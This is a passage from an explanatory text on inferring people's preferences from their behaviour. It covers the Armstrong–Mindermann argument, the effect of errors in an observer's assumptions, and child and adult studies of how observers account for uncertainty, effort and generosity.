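An observer could also use data about what goes on inside the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his manner that he will win. Both explanations fit her action, but if the observer could see that her reasoning used only the cards and aimed for a win,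 the first would be more likely. But the observer would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and winning.

The observer can also ask Alice what she wants. Her answer is more behaviour, so it helps only if people usually say what they want. But this is much easier to believe than that they usually say the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, so these people must share some assumptions. Their argument shows that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour and simplicity alone, but they hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the rest.

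### When the assumptions are wrong

Stronger assumptions rule out more explanations, possibly including the true one. Suppose the student likes Korean food best and walks behind the building each day to post a letter. The observer in the earlier example doesn't consider this reason for the walk. After the first walk, the observer thinks the Mexican truck is 7.6 times as likely as the Korean one to be the student's favourite. If the observer treats the student's beliefs on each day as independent, the ratio rises to about 440 after three identical walks, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

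The observer could discover the mistake on a day when the Mexican truck is there. If the student looks at it and still returns to the Korean truck, he probably doesn't like Mexican food best. Repeating the same situation can't reveal this, so the observer needs situations in which the explanations predict different actions.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded in a 2024 paper that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. Lang and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for errors about what people believe. If the feedback would be enough to identify the person's values, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

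However, what counts as "small" depends on the case. Suppose outcome X is worth 10 more to a user than outcome Y, and the user rates two logs without seeing which outcome occurred. The table shows what an observer would infer after misjudging the user's credences by four percentage points.

| User's credences in X after each log | Difference between the ratings | Credences the observer assumes | Inferred difference between X and Y |
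|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 8 | 86% and 14% | 11.1 |
| 55% and 45% | 1 | 51% and 49% | 50 |

When the user is nearly as uncertain after seeing the logs as before, a slight error about the user's beliefs makes the inferred difference five times too large. Showing the user clearer evidence of what happened would help the observer more than collecting more ratings of the same logs.

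## How children and adults allow for another person's uncertainty

Researchers often test models of preference inference against the judgements of untrained observers, as in the food-truck experiments. Those observers may be wrong, so researchers need to find out both how people reason about someone who is uncertain and how often they reach the right answer.

### Choosing without knowing what one likes

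People can be unsure of their own tastes as well as of the world. Someone who buys a rambutan for the first time hasn't shown that they like rambutans. *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports seven experiments that tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this.

In the first experiment, 16 children met two puppets. One knew what rambutans and African cucumbers taste like, and the other had never seen either fruit. Both picked the same fruit and took a bite, after which one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!" The children had to work out which puppet said which, and all 16 thought the knowledgeable one had said "Yum!"

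This is the better guess. Suppose each puppet has a 50% chance of liking each fruit. The ignorant puppet will like its pick 50% of the time. The knowledgeable one will like its pick 75% of the time, because there is a 25% chance that it dislikes both fruits. If only one puppet likes what it picked, the odds are 3 to 1 (0.75 · 0.5 against 0.25 · 0.5) that it is the knowledgeable one. An observer who thought that people always like what they choose would expect both puppets to say "Yum!"

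Three more experiments with the fruits varied what the children knew and what they had to infer.

| What the children knew | What they had to infer | Children who gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which one liked its fruit | 16 of 16 |
| Which puppet liked its fruit | Which one had never tasted it before | 24 of 32 |
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which one changed its mind after a bite | 15 of 16 |
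| Which puppet changed its mind | Which one had never tasted the fruit before | 13 of 16 |

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues then made one option require more effort. Both puppets chose a tomato at the top of a long staircase over corn within easy reach, but only one had looked behind the doors and seen the stairs. Of 16 children, 14 said the puppet that had seen the stairs was the one that really liked tomatoes.

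These children might simply have picked the puppet that had done more, so for another 16 children the stairs led to the corn. The puppet that had looked might now be choosing the tomato only to avoid the climb, so the other puppet's choice is better evidence that it likes tomatoes. Adults who did the task online picked the other puppet, but the children split nine to seven in favour of the puppet that had looked.

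The difference between 14 and 9 is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference in a similar experiment about which puppet changed its mind (13 of 16 against 8 of 16). But when the two experiments are combined, 27 of the children's 32 choices in the main versions were for the puppet that had looked, compared with 17 of 32 in the controls. So large a gap would rarely arise by chance, so the children were probably not just picking the more active puppet.

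A simpler rule could still explain most of the answers. Ted Ruffman reported in 1996 that children sometimes assume an ignorant person will get things wrong. Under this rule, the ignorant puppet is the one that says "Yuck!" and the one that changes its mind. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that the rule fails when the stairs lead to the corn. It implies that the ignorant puppet wrongly expected to climb for the tomato and chose it anyway. Children should then have said that this puppet really liked tomatoes, but they didn't. However, correct reasoning about expected utility leads to the same answer, as the adults showed, so the children's failure to give it is a problem for both explanations.

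### What an ignorant person will try

In a better test, the ignorant person succeeds. In *Ignorance = doing what is reasonable*, Aboody, Flowers and colleagues (2019) showed 72 children a toy with a red button between two black ones. Only the red button made it play music. Two puppets learned this too. One of them then secretly played with two more toys, which looked the same, and found out how they worked.

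Next, the children saw each puppet start one of the new toys on its first try. One puppet pressed the red button, and the other pressed a black button, which happened to be the right one for its toy. The children had to say which puppet had played with the toys in secret.

An observer who modelled ignorance as equal chances could not answer. If the ignorant puppet presses each button with probability 1/3 and the knowledgeable one always presses the right button, there are two possibilities:

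- The puppet that pressed black knew the toys, and the other pressed red by luck: 1 · 1/3
- The puppet that pressed red knew the toys, and the other pressed the right black button by luck: 1 · 1/3

Suppose instead that an ignorant puppet has a 90% chance of trying the button that worked before and a 5% chance of trying each of the others. The first possibility then has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.05, so the odds are 18 to 1 that the puppet that pressed black knew the toys.

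Among four-year-olds, 37.5% gave that answer, compared with 66.7% of five-year-olds and 70.8% of six-year-olds. The result for four-year-olds could easily be due to chance, but the improvement with age was statistically significant. By five or six, many children seem to expect an ignorant person to rely on past experience. A program that assumed the puppet thought every button equally likely to be the right one would not predict the children's judgements. It would also misinterpret real people's choices whenever they try what has worked before.

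Aboody and colleagues mention other ways the children could have reached this answer. The children may have thought the red button was the obvious one to try, whatever the puppets had learned. The puppets also explained their choices, and the word "but" in one explanation may have been a clue. The puppet that pressed the black button said that the red button had worked on the first toy, "but this black button makes this toy go".

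The children might also have attributed knowledge to whichever puppet surprised them. In a second experiment, 72 children therefore learned how the new toy worked before they saw both puppets fail to start it. One pressed the red button and the other pressed the wrong black one. 54% of four-year-olds, 58% of five-year-olds and 71% of six-year-olds said the puppet that pressed black knew more, and only the six-year-olds did so reliably.

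This second result is little evidence of whether observers assume equal chances. A puppet that knew only that the red button didn't work would press one of the black ones, while a puppet that chose at random might press any of the three. Even an observer who assumed equal chances would therefore think that the puppet that pressed black probably knew more.

### What looking and refusing to look reveal

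Children also judge what someone knows by when that person looks. In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) had two puppets name the toy animals under some cups. One named each animal and then lifted the cup, while the other lifted the cup first. Both were always right. Of 64 four- and five-year-olds, 69% said that the puppet that answered before looking had peeked earlier, and 75% expected it to know what was under another cup. Half of these children were in an exact repeat of the original experiment, which gave similar results.

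How much an observer can infer from a person's refusal to look depends on how hard looking would have been. For example, lifting a box to see inside might lower a strong person's utility by 1 unit and a weak person's by 5. If both refuse, the observer can infer that seeing the contents is worth less than 1 to the strong person, but only that it is worth less than 5 to the weak one. If both lift the box, seeing the contents must be worth at least 5 to the weak person but may be worth only 1 to the strong one.

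Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (2021, *In Pursuit of Knowledge*) tested whether four- and five-year-olds reason like this. Children watched a strong puppet lift a box easily and a weak puppet struggle with it. The experimenter then invited each puppet to lift a second box to see what was underneath.

| What the children saw | Question | Predicted answer | Children who gave it | Children who gave it without seeing the puppets' decisions |
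|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both puppets refused | Who already knew what was there? | The strong puppet | 75% of 48 | 67% of 24 |
| Both puppets lifted the box | Who really wanted to know? | The weak puppet | 67% of 48 | 42% of 24 |

The last column matters because young children sometimes assume that strong people also know more. Most children thought the strong puppet knew what was under the box even when they had not seen anyone refuse to lift it, so the first result is weak evidence that they considered the effort of looking. The second result is better evidence because seeing the weak puppet make the effort changed the children's answers, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Aboody and colleagues also compared the two explanations across all four groups. In their fullest comparison, the results were about 20 times as likely if children weighed effort against information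 as if they relied on strength alone.

The question about refusal also made the task easier, because the children learned from it that one puppet already knew what was there. Someone watching a real refusal would have to consider that the person might not be curious.

### How adults rank the evidence in a choice

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), adults judged simpler choices, where the chooser knew exactly what was on offer. The 85 students ranked 47 choices by imaginary people according to how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, X. For about half of the students, the items were sweets in bags. For the others, the items were electric shocks, and the students judged how well each person tolerated shock X.

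The model combines softmax choice with Bayes' rule. In one of Jern and colleagues' worked examples, each sweet has a utility of 1 or 2, and the observer initially believes there is a 40% probability that X has the higher utility. The same calculation for four choices gives the following results.

| Chosen bag | Other bags | Probability that X has the higher utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
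| A and X | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, or B | 56% |

In the first row, the person gets X either way, so the choice doesn't show whether they wanted X. In the second, they may have wanted A, or just more sweets. In the last, they passed up two other bags to get only X.

With sweets, the model's ranking of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking. A shortcut based only on how likely each choice would be if X were the person's favourite correlated at −0.51. It did badly because it left out other reasons for the choice. For example, someone offered a single bag is certain to take it, so by the shortcut's measure that choice is excellent evidence of a liking for X.

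The model's correlation was lower for shocks, at 0.90 or 0.93 depending on how it compared the choices. The students also agreed less with one another about shocks. One student's ranking typically correlated with the average at 0.76, compared with 0.90 for sweets. A model that predicts the average well may therefore predict a single observer much less well.

In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly. This supports using softmax choice to model how observers reason, whether or not it describes how choosers behave.

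### Judging generosity when the chooser is unsure

Observers judging how much a person cares about others need to consider what that person knew when choosing. Suppose Adam takes two treats from a box of two cupcakes and two brownies, and Bea will get the rest. Bea values a treat of her favourite kind at 3 and one of the other kind at 1, but a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much to her as the first.

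| What Adam leaves | Value to Bea if she prefers cupcakes | Value to Bea if she prefers brownies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cupcakes | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Adam doesn't know what Bea likes, the considerate choice is to hedge for her by leaving one of each, but if he knows that she prefers cupcakes, he should leave both cupcakes. An observer who ignored what Adam knew could mistake a considerate choice for an indifferent one, or the reverse.

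Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, proposed a model in which the chooser's utility is

w₁ · (value to the chooser) + w₂ · (expected value to the other person)

where w₁ and w₂ are how much the chooser cares about each. Given what the chooser liked, knew and took, the model estimates both weights.

In their first experiment, 40 American adults rated how much the chooser cared about each person's preferences in 24 cases like this one. When the chooser preferred brownies and didn't know the other person's taste, participants thought that leaving one of each showed more care than taking both brownies. When the chooser knew that the other person preferred cupcakes, participants thought that taking both brownies showed more care. That choice suited both people, and participants gave the chooser credit for it even though it involved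 no sacrifice. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the average ratings.

A second experiment replaced stated preferences with a record of what each person had bought on five earlier visits to a bakery. Sometimes the chooser had not seen the other person's purchases. The model again did well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.58 for a version in which generosity depended only on the chooser's sacrifice, and 0.01 for one in which it depended only on what the other person received.

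Davis and colleagues added the assumption that a second treat is worth less than the first because an earlier version of the model conflicted with known results. If a second treat is worth as much as the first, leaving two cupcakes and leaving one of each have the same expected value to someone whose taste is unknown, so neither choice shows more care. The model therefore succeeds partly because it was changed to fit known results. But the assumption also improved its predictions in the second experiment, where the correlation without it was 0.71.

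The model assumes that a chooser who knows nothing about the other person considers all of that person's possible preferences equally likely. This assumption worked here but failed to explain children's judgements about the toys, because the puppets had relevant experience and these choosers had none. When choosers had seen the other person's purchases, the model started from equal probabilities and updated them using those purchases.

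### Whether the observers are right

The puppets, the imaginary sweet-eaters and the student in the food-truck experiments had no true preferences for observers to recover. If real people usually leave one of each treat because they like variety themselves, the judgements from both Davis and colleagues' participants and the model were too generous.

A model's ratings of how generous people are can also correlate highly with observers' ratings but be consistently too high or too low. If observers rate three people's concern for others at 1, 2 and 3 out of 5 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, even though the model overestimates every rating by 2 points.

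Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to guess either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of each volunteer and said which showed the volunteer trying to guess the number and which the shape. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had told the volunteers what to find out. Guessing would be right half the time.

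In the first experiment, 100 observers were right 76% of the time. But the box held coins when the volunteers were guessing the number and one large object when they were guessing the shape, so the observers could have been reacting to how the contents moved the box. When the box held the same 20 small cubes both times, accuracy fell to 64%, still clearly better than chance. The observers also did better than chance with volunteers who had guessed wrongly in both rounds, so they could recognise what someone wanted to know even when that person failed to find it out.

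Those experiments compared two kinds of exploration, whereas Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Learning or doing?*, tested whether people can tell exploration from practical action. They made 216 videos of people shaking a box either to learn about its contents or to do something to them, such as shuffling them or making them jump. Another 100 people watched the videos and could tell the two apart, even when they didn't know which goals were involved. *Learning looks different from doing* adds that observers who misidentified a goal tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, or one kind of doing with another.

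An observer who recognises exploration is less likely to mistake it for a preference. In these videos, exploratory movements looked different from other movements, but someone who orders an unfamiliar dish to try it may look just like someone ordering a favourite. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to know what the person had eaten before.

How accurately observers infer a person's goal may also depend on how well that person explores. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, had 110 adults watch recordings of people moving objects on a screen to learn either how heavy the objects were or what force connected them. Observers were better at identifying a player's goal when the player achieved it.

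In most of these tasks, observers also had more information than they normally would. *When giving more makes you look worse* criticises earlier research on social judgements for often telling participants what the person would gain or lose from each action. Outside the laboratory, an observer may not know what someone's options were or how much effort they involved. The children's tasks also offered only two answers and asked directly about knowledge or desire, so they don't show that children would think about either without a prompt.

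The samples were also narrow. The child studies that give locations recruited mainly at museums and preschools in American cities, and Davis and colleagues recruited American participants online. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that Chinese children reach some milestones in understanding other minds in a different order, so the ages at which American children succeed may not apply elsewhere.

To test preference inference directly, researchers would need real choosers whose preferences they had measured in some other way. For example, shoppers could privately rank ten snacks and then choose among a few of them, some in unmarked wrappers. Observers who knew which wrappers were unmarked would try to infer each shopper's ranking from the choices. The researchers could then score both the observers and the model against the shoppers' rankings, although they would have to assume that the shoppers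 had ranked honestly and knew their own tastes.
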